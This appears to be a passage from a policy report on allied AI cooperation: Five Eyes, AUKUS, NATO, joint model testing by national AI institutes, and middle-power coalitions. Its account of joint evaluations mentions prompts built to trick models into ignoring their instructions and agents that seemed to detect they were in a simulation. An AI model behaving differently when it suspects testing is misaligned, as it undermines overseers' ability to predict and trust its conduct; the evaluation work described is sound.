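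Britain therefore asks Washington. The US agency can agree, refuse, contact Berlin itself or write a shorter version that leaves out how it got the information. American officials call this version a tearline, because it once sat below a line where the reader could tear the page. Germany might receive the company's name and the hackers' internet addresses. That would be enough to protect the data centres, but German analysts could not judge for themselves how reliable the warning was.

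Governments share more secrets when they know that a recipient will ask before passing them on, but asking takes time. Permission is harder to get for a report that combines several governments' intelligence, because each of them must agree. If a British assessment draws on intelligence from four foreign governments and each independently agrees to its release with probability 0.9, Britain can release the whole text only about 66 percent of the time.

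Originator control can also keep secrets from a country's own parliament. In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court let the government withhold a list of search terms from a parliamentary inquiry. The list came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the court accepted that disclosing it without American consent could damage cooperation between the intelligence services. No court enforces originator control between governments, but a government that breaks it can expect to receive less intelligence in future.

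### Five Eyes

Five Eyes grew out of the UKUSA agreement, which British and American authorities signed in March 1946 to continue their wartime work on intercepted communications. Under the agreement, each side would give the other its intercepted messages, translations and codebreaking methods unless both agreed to an exception. Each also promised to get the other's consent before working with an outsider in this field. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had all become partners by 1956.

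Members can still withhold intelligence from each other. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States some intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean, because it did not want to take part in military strikes it considered illegal. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, disputed the report. If the report was accurate, even the closest intelligence partners set conditions on how others use their intelligence, and can disagree about one subject without ending cooperation on the rest.

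Larger and richer democracies have not been able to join Five Eyes. In 2021 a US congressional committee asked for a report on the benefits and risks of including Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, and none has joined. A candidate would need compatible secrecy laws, clearances and networks. Japan passed a general law on state secrets only in 2013, and its system for clearing people in private companies to handle sensitive economic information took effect in 2025. Such laws take a few years to pass, but the five members have also spent decades posting staff to one another's agencies, dividing up interception work and learning how their partners behave after a leak.

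The Five Eyes members also invite outsiders to join them for single tasks. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 described a wider group of 14 countries, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, that cooperated on narrower intelligence subjects. In November 2023 the British and American cybersecurity agencies, with agencies from 16 other countries, issued guidelines for building secure AI systems. In December 2025 German and Dutch agencies joined all five members in publishing advice on using AI in industrial control systems. These AI publications contain no secrets, so a new partner adds expertise and readers without adding a risk of leaks.

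The five have become more active on AI since then. On 1 May 2026 their cybersecurity agencies published a guide to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guide is for organisations that design, operate or use these systems, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026).

On 22 June officials from all five countries warned that the latest AI was about to make hackers much more capable (Reuters, *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*, 2026). They expected models with these abilities to reach the public within months rather than years (Stanciuc, *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*, 2026). *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) called the warning a rare call to action.

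The timing was awkward because Washington had issued its order barring foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models only ten days earlier. The five governments could agree on the danger, but four of them had no assured access to the best tools for finding flaws in their own software. Washington could have explained the order to its partners through Five Eyes' secure channels, but the UKUSA agreement gives them no right to use an American company's product.

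Britain and Canada have since decided to use those channels for AI. In October 2026 they renewed their partnership on AI security (*Great Britain: UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*). They will exchange sensitive reports on AI security "through appropriate Five Eyes channels" and regularly share what they know about what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them. They are also considering staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Two members can thus start new work without waiting for the other three, and without having to build a secure network or agree on how to handle each other's secrets.

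### AUKUS and its licensing exemption

AUKUS began in 2021 with a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, now called Pillar I. Pillar II covers AI and autonomy, and fields such as quantum technology, cyber operations and hypersonic missiles, according to the Australian Department of Defence. For Pillar II, members have to move designs, software and equipment between companies as well as reports between agencies. American arms-export rules, known as ITAR, normally require a State Department licence for such transfers.

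In August 2024 the three governments exempted one another from many of these licences. Australia estimated that 70 percent of ITAR-controlled exports from the United States to Australia would no longer need a licence (Defense One, 2024).

Under the final rule, published as the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), a US company needs no licence to send, for example, software for recognising ships by their sound to a British supplier if four main conditions are met. The US company must be registered with the department and eligible to export. The British supplier must be on a list of authorised users, which both governments vet. The software must stay within the three AUKUS countries, and it must not appear on the Excluded Technology List.

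If the supplier later wants to send the software to Norway, it needs American permission. The exemption therefore keeps a form of originator control. The department declined one commenter's request to let the partners pass unclassified items to other NATO and Five Eyes countries in support of AUKUS. It also declined to extend the exemption to Canada, because Congress had authorised one only for Britain and Australia. Canada has an older exemption with different terms.

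The Excluded Technology List covers many missile components, some devices that protect equipment from tampering, and classified technology in several fields. It can apply even when no American secret is shared. The department confirmed that a US company would need permission to give Australia's defence department classified advice on certain military electronics, even if the company used only information that Australia had supplied.

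The department checked licence requests for Britain and Australia over three months and found that the list made about 18 percent of them ineligible for the exemption. It processed those in 16.6 days on average. More than 700 British and Australian organisations had become authorised users by the end of 2025. These are good figures for routine trade, but in a count of requests, a minor spare part has the same weight as the design of a new sensor. The count also omits transfers that companies made under the exemption, which needed no request, and projects they never started.

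The list matters more for the newest technology. In May 2026 the partners chose their first "signature project" for Pillar II, a set of sensors, weapons and supporting systems for underwater drones. Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026) points out that the list still covered classified equipment carried by such drones, so the exemption might not apply to the project's most sensitive parts. In a joint statement released by the US Department of War, the ministers promised to narrow the list.

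### What Pillar II has produced in AI

In April 2023 the three AUKUS countries flew a mixed group of drones over an army training area in England. While the drones were in flight, the countries retrained the AI models that identified targets. They also exchanged models with one another. The trial is a precedent for sharing model weights between allies, although leaking a small model for spotting vehicles would be much less dangerous than leaking a frontier model.

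A 2024 agreement strengthened the basis for this work. The partners have since tested early versions of an AI Toolbox for training, retraining and sharing models, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2026), a written answer to parliament. They have also written algorithms that help their P-8 patrol aircraft find adversaries faster. Janes reported that during the Talisman Sabre exercise in July 2025, Australia's navy, operating from a base in New South Wales, handed the Royal Navy control of a large underwater drone in Britain.

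British members of parliament were not satisfied with trials. According to the UK Defence Journal, they pointed out that the machines in recent exercises had been designed separately, although the AUKUS partners were supposed to develop them jointly under Pillar II. Air Marshal Tim Jones conceded, "We are not scaling these things yet." Companies complained that nobody had told them what to build.

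Stephen Lovegrove, the British prime minister's special representative on AUKUS, blamed the slow progress on too many projects with too little money. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), he said a good project should be advanced, useful to all three countries wherever they fight, and able to draw on expertise from each, and that all three should be willing to pay for it. He said few ideas met these criteria, and that his review had led the partners to narrow the list to about four. The criteria would exclude a lot of worthwhile AI research, but they would also stop the three governments from announcing work that only one of them wants.

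In April, the House of Commons Defence Committee's *8th Report* (2026) found inadequate progress on Pillar II, which it said was "rapidly losing credibility". It also found that the three countries did not recognise one another's security clearances for AUKUS work. An engineer who went to help a partner country could lose their British clearance and, after returning home, be unable to work on secret projects until a new application succeeded. The committee wanted a plan within six months to fix this. In June, the Cabinet Office (2026) answered a question about progress by promising a later response to the report.

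The underwater project is more concrete than what came before. Britain has committed £150 million and will lead work on three of the payloads, which all three fleets should be able to use from 2027, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats*. As of October 2026, the governments had not said what would follow it, according to Shephard Media's *Five years on*. AUKUS has made it easier to trade military technology, but five years after its founding its AI work consists mostly of prototypes and trials. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian think tank ASPI, credits the partners with building useful mechanisms for experiments and argues that people will judge the pillar by its results.

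### Adding Japan, one project at a time

In September 2024 the AUKUS leaders named uncrewed vessels as a first area for cooperation with Japan and opened talks with Canada, New Zealand and South Korea about Pillar II, The Japan Times (2024) reported. Ten months later, Japan joined an exercise on underwater communications at Jervis Bay in Australia. It had previously only observed, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Japan’s participation in an experimental exercise on maritime autonomous systems* (2025).

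Support for further expansion soon fell. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), British lawmakers said in September 2025 that the three countries should first prove the idea among themselves. Lovegrove told the committee he was agnostic about expansion. He said Japan, France or South Korea might have technology that the three lack, but that developing equipment with even one partner is difficult. In its April report, the committee recommended pausing expansion until the three had results.

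The committee's caution makes sense for full membership of Pillar II, since each new partner would bring its own requirements and secrecy rules, but it is less convincing for a single exercise. Japan could test communications with the three AUKUS navies without receiving their drone designs, and if the test failed, the three could continue without Japan. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that the rules for sharing maritime data determine who sees a live feed and who gets a briefing afterwards. A partner that contributes sensors to such a network is unlikely to accept only briefings for long.

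### NATO

NATO has to connect 32 armed forces, so its most useful tools are common standards. Members negotiate standardisation agreements, and each government then decides whether to adopt them and can record reservations. One agreement sets a common electronic format for secrecy labels, and another specifies how to attach those labels to files. A computer at a German headquarters can then check whether a file from Canada may be shared with all allies.

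In 2021 NATO adopted an AI strategy with six principles for military use, including lawfulness, reliability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It revised the strategy in July 2024 and called for a network of test sites for military AI. The principles give armies a shared set of questions, but each government checks its own weapons and may reach different conclusions.

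NATO has bought AI faster than its size would suggest. In March 2025 its technology agency acquired the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for its operational headquarters. The system combines data from many sources to help commanders understand a battle and choose targets. The purchase took only six months from the statement of requirements, because the agency was buying for NATO's own command and did not need all 32 member countries to agree to use the same product. It also made the headquarters dependent on an American supplier.

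For newer technology, the allies set up DIANA, which gives start-ups grants and access to test centres, and the NATO Innovation Fund, which invests €1 billion in technology companies. All 32 allies take part in DIANA but only 24 in the fund. The United States, France and Canada are among those that stayed out, so the fund is a rare circle inside NATO that doesn't depend on American money.

NATO often reaches consensus through a "silence procedure", in which a draft passes if nobody objects before a deadline. Even popular decisions can stall. Sweden applied to join in May 2022, but Turkey and then Hungary delayed its entry until March 2024.

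The allies have found ways around a blocked decision. In February 2003 France, Germany and Belgium stopped NATO from planning the defence of Turkey before the Iraq war. The others moved the question to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat. This worked because the committee already existed and because Germany and Belgium dropped their objections there. NATO abolished the committee in 2010, after France had rejoined most of the military structure.

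Governments can also act outside NATO. Britain leads the Joint Expeditionary Force, a group of ten northern European countries that are all now NATO members. Those that want to act can do so without the rest. After suspected sabotage of a power cable between Finland and Estonia in December 2024, the group activated Nordic Warden, a system that uses AI to identify ships that pose a risk to undersea cables and pipelines. It sends warnings to the ten countries and to NATO. The smaller group was thus able to start quickly, and NATO benefited without having to vote.

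NATO allies can withhold secrets from one another. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme because Turkey had bought a Russian air-defence system whose radar might have helped Russia learn how to detect the aircraft. Turkey stayed in the alliance. An AI circle with separate access rules for each project could likewise exclude a member from one project and keep it in the others.

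### How the three compare

| | Five Eyes | AUKUS Pillar II | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Sharing is the default for signals intelligence | Vetted organisations can trade items that are not excluded | Common secrecy rules, but members hold back their best intelligence |
| Speed | Two or more members can start at once | Nearly five years to the first signature project | Six months to buy Maven, 22 months to admit Sweden |
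| Scale | 5 states | 3 states, more than 700 authorised users outside the US | 32 states |
| Cost of entry | Decades of shared work, and the consent of the members | Money, expertise and compatible export laws | Consent of every ally, and a commitment to defend them |

AUKUS is slower than its small size would suggest. Having few members helps it reach decisions faster, but they still have to agree on what to build, pay for it and do the engineering, which takes just as long in a small group. Five Eyes can publish advice with far less effort.

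The best set of partners also doesn't match any of the three groups. In 2020, CSET recommended working on compatible military AI with Canada, Australia, Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan. Three of the six belong to Five Eyes and four to NATO, while Japan belongs to neither.

### Threat reports, evaluations and model weights

Threat reports would be the easiest to share more widely. The recipient usually needs to know what to look for, and a tearline can provide that without revealing the source. In the Megaspeed case, a few sentences naming the company and the type of server would have been enough, and Singapore could have received them without joining an intelligence alliance. A tearline could also carry advance notice of an order to withdraw a model.

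Model evaluations need two levels of secrecy. A government that tests whether a model can break into power stations can tell many partners how the model scored and which safeguards worked, but it should share the exact instructions that produced an attack only with people who have to reproduce or fix it. A laboratory could use NATO's electronic labels to attach different access rules to each part of a report. Originator control would need limits, because the government that ran a test could otherwise protect its own companies from criticism by forbidding any mention of a bad result. Members could agree in advance to always share warnings of serious danger with every member, without the technical details.

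Model weights are the hardest secrets to share because stolen weights remain useful until better models are freely available, whereas intelligence often loses value within weeks. Private companies also own most of the leading models, so a government may have no right to share them. A circle could partly solve this by keeping a list of vetted laboratories and power companies that may use a restricted model online, similar to AUKUS's authorised users. In the few cases where a partner needs the weights themselves, such as for a military system that must work without a connection, members could start with smaller models, as the AUKUS countries did in the 2023 drone trial.

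Governments can copy clearances, secrecy labels, tearlines and lists of approved users within a few years, and Japan has already built much of what it would need. But Five Eyes agencies share by default because they have a confidence in one another that other governments cannot copy. A new AI circle would have to start by letting each originator choose what to release and to whom, then share more as its members show that they can keep secrets.

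## Testing AI models together and agreeing safety rules

Most safety testing involves fewer secrets than intelligence work, so more states can take part in it. Suppose an American company lets Britain's AI Security Institute test a new model, then plans to sell it in Japan. Japan's own institute could repeat the whole test, but that would cost money and delay the launch. Under mutual recognition, Japanese officials would rely on the British result and concentrate on what the British tests had not covered. Governments have been preparing for this since 2024.

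### The network of institutes

The institutes' cooperation began with a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain got 28 countries, including China, to sign a broad declaration on AI risks, but China did not attend the second day, when a smaller group "with shared values" met, according to Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. Testing also became the work of a smaller group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network grew out of a statement of intent from the Seoul summit of May 2024, according to EOC's *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, and first met that November in San Francisco. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

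The United States was the network's first chair, but American priorities changed under President Trump. In 2025 his administration removed "safety" from the American institute's name, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* explains. The network took its present name in December 2025, also dropping "safety", and narrowed its purpose to the science of measuring and evaluating AI. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The narrower purpose probably helped to keep the United States in, because members that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to measure it. The American institute said in February that it would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" (CAISI (2026)).

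The network is still active. It met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance on good testing practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But its most recent joint test dates from July 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for a later one up to October 2026 and found none (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

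The United States has the leading AI companies but a small AI institute. The institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). It also has a lot of domestic work, including helping to test frontier models before release under the US government's own framework. In October the White House was reportedly planning to bring in three of the institute's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

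### Three joint tests

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. They gave it school mathematics problems and a reading test that included unanswerable questions. Both tests were too easy to reveal much about the model, but the institutes mainly wanted to compare their methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports these scores, in percent:

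| Test | Singapore | UK | US | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 6.5 |
| Mathematics, after corrections | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 1.6 |
| Reading | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 9.4 |

The teams found the cause of the mathematics gap by sharing their code and the model's transcripts. Their programs had extracted the model's answers differently and allowed it different amounts of text for its reasoning.

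The reading gap came from deliberate choices. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. If this had been a test of dangerous abilities and the three governments had agreed to restrict any model that scored above 80, the United States would have restricted this one and the other two would have allowed it.

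The second exercise, published in February 2025, compared how two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, responded in ten languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some asked for help with crimes or privacy violations, and others were meant to trick the models into ignoring their instructions. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin. Another AI model graded the answers, and fluent speakers checked its grades.

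*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the speakers judged an average of 85 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English. The automated grader disagreed with people on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 percent in Japanese. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help.

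People also disagreed. A French grader thought one answer was detailed enough to help a criminal, while an English grader passed a similar answer. The Canadian team pointed out that a request for the text of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test respect for copyright in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired in 2016.

Britain led a separate set of hacking tests in the same exercise. This time the institutes agreed on common software and prompts beforehand, which made the results faster to review, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

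The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, and the United States did not take part. Singapore led tests of fraud and data leaks, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The safer of two unnamed models passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the other passed 23 percent. The verdicts of two automated graders differed from people's on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. Some agents also seemed to detect that they were in a simulation, which makes it harder to predict their behavior outside one.

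Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests, with ten attempts at each task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of test affected the success rate far more than most of the settings that were varied. In one set of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not on others. Two laboratories that tried each task once could therefore get opposite results on many tasks without either making a mistake. Repeating each task reduces this problem, although going from five attempts to ten made little difference.

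Members gained different experience from the joint tests. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, while Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote ten tasks about fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Still, an institute that has only graded answers produced on another institute's computers is poorly placed to repeat a foreign test it doubts.

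### What Tokyo needs from London

Japan needs some access to the model before it can rely on the British result. Companies voluntarily let the British institute test unreleased models, and they can extend that access to a second government. In November 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model (Hersey, 2024, *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*). The network's first two exercises didn't need companies to grant access because they used models with public weights. In the London example, Japan would need to run at least a sample of the British tests on the version sold in Tokyo, because the developer may have changed the model since the British institute tested it.

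The two institutes also need a shared method that doesn't rely on English tests alone. In the Japanese results, attempts to trick one of the two models succeeded 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English. If London had tested that model only in English, Tokyo would have expected less than half the actual success rate in Japanese.

People reviewed 400 of the same model's answers to a different set of Japanese prompts and found 81 unacceptable. The automated grader caught only 41 of these. Newer models may be more consistent across languages, but Japan has to test them to find out. It could, for example, accept London's measurement of whether a model can write malicious code, and retest in Japanese whether the model refuses to do so.

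The network's new guidance covers much of what a shared method requires, including comparable settings, scoring rules and ways to bring out a model's full abilities. But it is only advice, and the network does not inspect laboratories to see whether they follow it.

Chemical regulators have gone much further. Since 1981, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, have had to accept one another's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed methods and quality rules. National inspectors check the laboratories. Each government accepts the data but still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. Japan could treat British AI test results the same way, but the agreed methods would need revising far more often because AI models, unlike chemicals, can get better at passing tests.

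Protected information is harder to share. The teams in the first exercise explained their different scores only after exchanging code and transcripts. But a transcript from a test of dangerous abilities might show how to carry out an attack. Published questions can also end up in a later model's training data and make its score meaningless. According to the AI Security Institute, Canada's institute therefore recommends that evaluators be open about their aims and methods but withhold such details. Japan would then have a score it could not fully check. Britain and Canada can exchange sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels, but Japan would need a separate arrangement. Scott and Pan recommend that Britain and the United States share their evaluation results with other countries and build systems for partners to analyse them in real time.

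Finally, Japan needs legal authority to act on the result. If the British institute found that the model could help with serious cyberattacks, it could warn the developer but could not stop the sale. Japan's AI law of 2025 lets the government investigate and advise companies but sets no fines. The EU's AI Act is stronger, because it lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. Officials who ban a product may still have to defend the decision in court, where a summary of a foreign test is weak evidence without the transcripts.

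### Three circles that write rules

Three wider circles deal with how companies and governments should manage AI risks. None of them requires Japan to accept a British test.

| | Hiroshima process | OECD AI principles | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 2023, in the G7 | 2019; revised in 2024 | Opened for signature in September 2024 |
| Participants | G7 and EU; 49 countries and regions in a wider Friends Group at its launch in 2024 | 47 adherents at the 2024 revision, including the EU | 10 first signatories, including the UK, US, Israel and EU; Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed later |
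| Commitment | Voluntary code for AI developers | Political commitment by governments | Treaty, binding on those that ratify it |
| Checks | Companies publish answers to a questionnaire | The OECD tracks national policies | Parties report to a joint conference |

The Hiroshima code lists 11 actions for developers, such as testing models before release, reporting incidents and publishing a model's limits. Governments encourage companies to follow the code but have not promised to require it. The OECD opened a reporting scheme for the code in February 2025, and 20 organisations submitted the first reports. Thirteen companies had pledged to take part from the start, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Seven of the 13 were Japanese, which suggests that the process has the most influence in the country that launched it. Nobody verifies the answers, so the reports are better evidence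 that companies will describe their safety work than that they do it well. In the London example, Japanese officials could at least compare the developer's description with the British result.

The OECD principles have had influence mainly by shaping other rules, rather than through OECD enforcement. Both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention use definitions of AI based on the OECD's. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) points out that the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Russia, took its non-binding 2019 AI principles from the OECD's. Many adherents have since published AI strategies, but they might have done so anyway. The United States has recently pulled back from this work, according to Scott and Pan.

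The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation with 46 members, separate from the EU. Its convention would require parties to assess AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people ways to challenge harmful uses. It covers governments' own use of AI but lets each party decide how to deal with private companies. It excludes national defence and lets parties exempt their national security work. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members. No signatory ratified it in the first year, so the only binding text of the three was not yet in force while the voluntary scheme was collecting its first reports.

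### Risk, growth and the Manchester Compact

Governments do not divide neatly into two camps over how much to emphasise AI's risks. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China and about 60 other participants signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, Britain partly because it thought the statement included too little on security. Since then many allies have moved closer to the American emphasis on growth. The EU has proposed delaying parts of its AI Act, and the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement favour light regulation.

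Britain changed direction in November 2026. Its AI Security Institute warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it was highly uncertain about this. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims:

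- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The British institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham wants leaders to agree the compact at their Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He has also offered other countries the institute's help with testing, which may matter sooner than the compact because Japan could use it without waiting for 20 other G20 members to agree on a text.

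Unlike the testing network and the G7, the G20 includes both the United States and China, whose companies make nearly all frontier models. But the G20 decides by consensus, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. With the 95 percent odds per member used earlier for Wassenaar, a text would have a 34 percent chance of passing the 21-member G20, or 7 percent if the chance of American agreement were only one in five. Turobov studied 71 G20 documents on AI from 2016 to 2024 and found that none described AI as a race or rivalry. He sees this as evidence that the G20 can protect cooperation from wider conflicts, but countries can agree on cooperative language more easily when none of them has to change what it does.

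British and American policies are closer than their leaders' speeches suggest. The US government tests frontier models before release, and Burnham has announced a partnership with Washington on using AI to defend critical infrastructure, according to diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*. The hardest issue is probably whether an international agreement should require American companies to submit to tests and act on the results.

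Incident reporting and independent checks are the easiest of Burnham's aims to turn into rules, because a government can require a company to file a report or admit an evaluator. A government cannot yet guarantee that people will stay in control of far more capable systems, because its own experts lack evidence that the techniques for keeping control would work. It could promise to stop companies from building such systems until the techniques are shown to work, but the published proposal does not include that promise.

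### How many states safety rules need

Safety rules can usually achieve more than export controls when some countries don't join. A single supplier outside the agreement can undo an export control, but Japan, for example, can still test models from countries outside a testing agreement before allowing their sale in Japan. Each new member also adds languages, evaluators and reports of accidents, and a larger combined market gives developers more reason to cooperate.

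Rules on sales do not fully protect Japan, because anyone can download a model with public weights, and a criminal overseas can use an untested model to attack a Japanese hospital. Each government also has a reason to be laxer than the others, as with any costly standard. A limit on building dangerous systems, like an export control, would need the few countries able to build them to take part. Such a limit agreed between the United States and China could do more than a treaty among 100 countries that included neither.

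The Manchester Compact would therefore work better as several agreements than as one. The whole G20 could adopt a common form for reporting incidents, and any country with a competent laboratory could join an agreement to accept test data. Limits on the most dangerous AI development would have to start with the United States and China, and waiting for the other 19 members would mostly add delay.

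## Groups of middle powers that do not depend on the United States

Most American allies run AI on American chips, cloud services and models, and the US government can withhold all three. In June 2026 it gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice to cut off foreign users of two models, as García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) recount in *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper for the Portulans Institute, a Washington think tank. An ally that relies on American models can lose them with little warning, but one that avoids them may fall behind. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) call these outcomes dependency and weakness in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*.

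No middle power can avoid the choice on its own. The *Blueprint*, a memo by 29 researchers published by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, compares computing capacity in October 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The United States had 1,079,000, China 231,000 and the other six G7 countries together 79,000.

Researchers have proposed that middle powers bargain with suppliers as a group, specialise in different parts of the supply chain, or build models together.

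### Bargaining together and specialising

Governments can use their purchasing power to bargain with AI suppliers. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, points out that EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. It proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit a fixed share of their purchases in fields such as telecommunications and robotics to AI systems that meet common terms. For example, a hospital could require that its data stay under local law and that it be able to switch providers. Companies could borrow against the promised orders, and each government would open its tenders to the others' suppliers.

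The €2 trillion also pays for roads and school meals, so the AI share is far smaller. World trade rules restrict discrimination against foreign suppliers, with exceptions for security. Still, this money is already in public budgets, so governments could start without agreeing on a new common fund.

Middle powers also control chokepoints, including lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. Brookings advises against threatening to withhold them, because that would invite a confrontation with Washington. Liu notes that such threats can backfire, as when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019 and South Korea built up its own producers.

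García-Herrero and Dutta favour specialisation. They graded seven economies on 11 layers of AI production and seven kinds of governance, such as the ability to test models. The EU led on five kinds of governance but only one layer of production, chipmaking equipment, where it relies on ASML. Taiwan led in chip fabrication but had the lowest grade for every kind of governance. In their proposed coalition, Europe would lead on rules, Taiwan would make chips, South Korea would make memory, Japan would design rules for sharing data and India would contribute its experience with digital public services.

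None of these members designs AI chips that rival Nvidia's, so specialisation leaves a gap in the technology for which they depend most on others. García-Herrero and Dutta propose partly filling this gap with shared computing capacity. This capacity, which they compare to a spare wheel, would keep essential services running during a cut-off while governments negotiated. They acknowledge that a member with enough computers of its own might stop sharing them but still benefit from the coalition's bargaining power. To reduce this risk, they propose agreeing the rules before building anything, but they leave open whether that would be enough.

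### The Oxford blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to build frontier models together but do not list which countries would join. Their term "bridge powers" covers any country that has substantial AI talent, data and computing capacity but is too small to stay at the frontier alone.

The case for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people later use it. If a training run costs $6.6 billion, ten equal partners pay $660 million each and 20 pay $330 million. Each partner still gets the whole model, whereas a fixed stock of chips gives each member less as the group grows. The cost of running the model does rise with use, but each country could pay for its own use.

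The partnership would start with public supercomputers such as JUPITER in Germany, which has 24,000 AI chips, and then add five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. The gigafactories are behind that schedule. According to Brookings, the European Commission did not open the tender, which now covers up to seven sites, until July 2026, and the first site will probably not operate until mid-2028. Developers can spread some training across several countries, but the *Blueprint* predicts that concentrated sites will keep an advantage and recommends a few core facilities.

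Appointed managers would run the project under the members' oversight, without waiting for consensus on each decision. The *Blueprint* sets no voting rule, but Brookings suggests a supermajority for major allocations of money and computing time. If each member has a 95 percent chance of approving a proposal, as assumed earlier, a ten-member group would pass it about 99 percent of the time with eight votes required, compared with 60 percent under consensus.

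Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff. In return, they might receive equal rights to the model or rights in proportion to their contributions. The founders would also decide whether to publish the model, license it or keep it on central servers. If they published it, outsiders could use it without contributing, so states would have less reason to join. Secrecy would preserve the incentive to join but might put off researchers who want to do open work.

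On security, the *Blueprint* focuses on outside threats. It warns that the owner of a rented data centre could copy the partnership's work, tamper with it or cut off access, so it recommends using as little foreign-owned computing capacity as possible. It says much less about leaks from members. If each member carries the 2 percent yearly risk used earlier for intelligence groups, a ten-member project would have an 18 percent chance of at least one serious leak in any given year. Keeping the weights at one or two sites and letting members use the model online would reduce that risk.

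The project would also need researchers. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The count includes people who now work in California, so it doesn't measure how many would move.

### What a coalition could afford

The *Blueprint* projects the cost of a leading training run and a leading computing cluster but gives no total budget. Brookings estimates how much money a coalition would need, and how much it could raise, for AI in industry and robotics. Neither García-Herrero nor Dutta and Liu estimate the cost of their proposals.

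| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capital spending by five US companies in 2026 | Over $700 billion |
| Coalition's needs for industrial AI, over several years | Several hundred billion dollars |
| What European and national funds could plausibly provide | Tens of billions of dollars |
| Planned EU gigafactories, public and private money | €30 billion (about $35 billion) |
| One leading computing cluster in 2028 | $20.6 billion |
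| One leading training run in 2028 | $6.6 billion |

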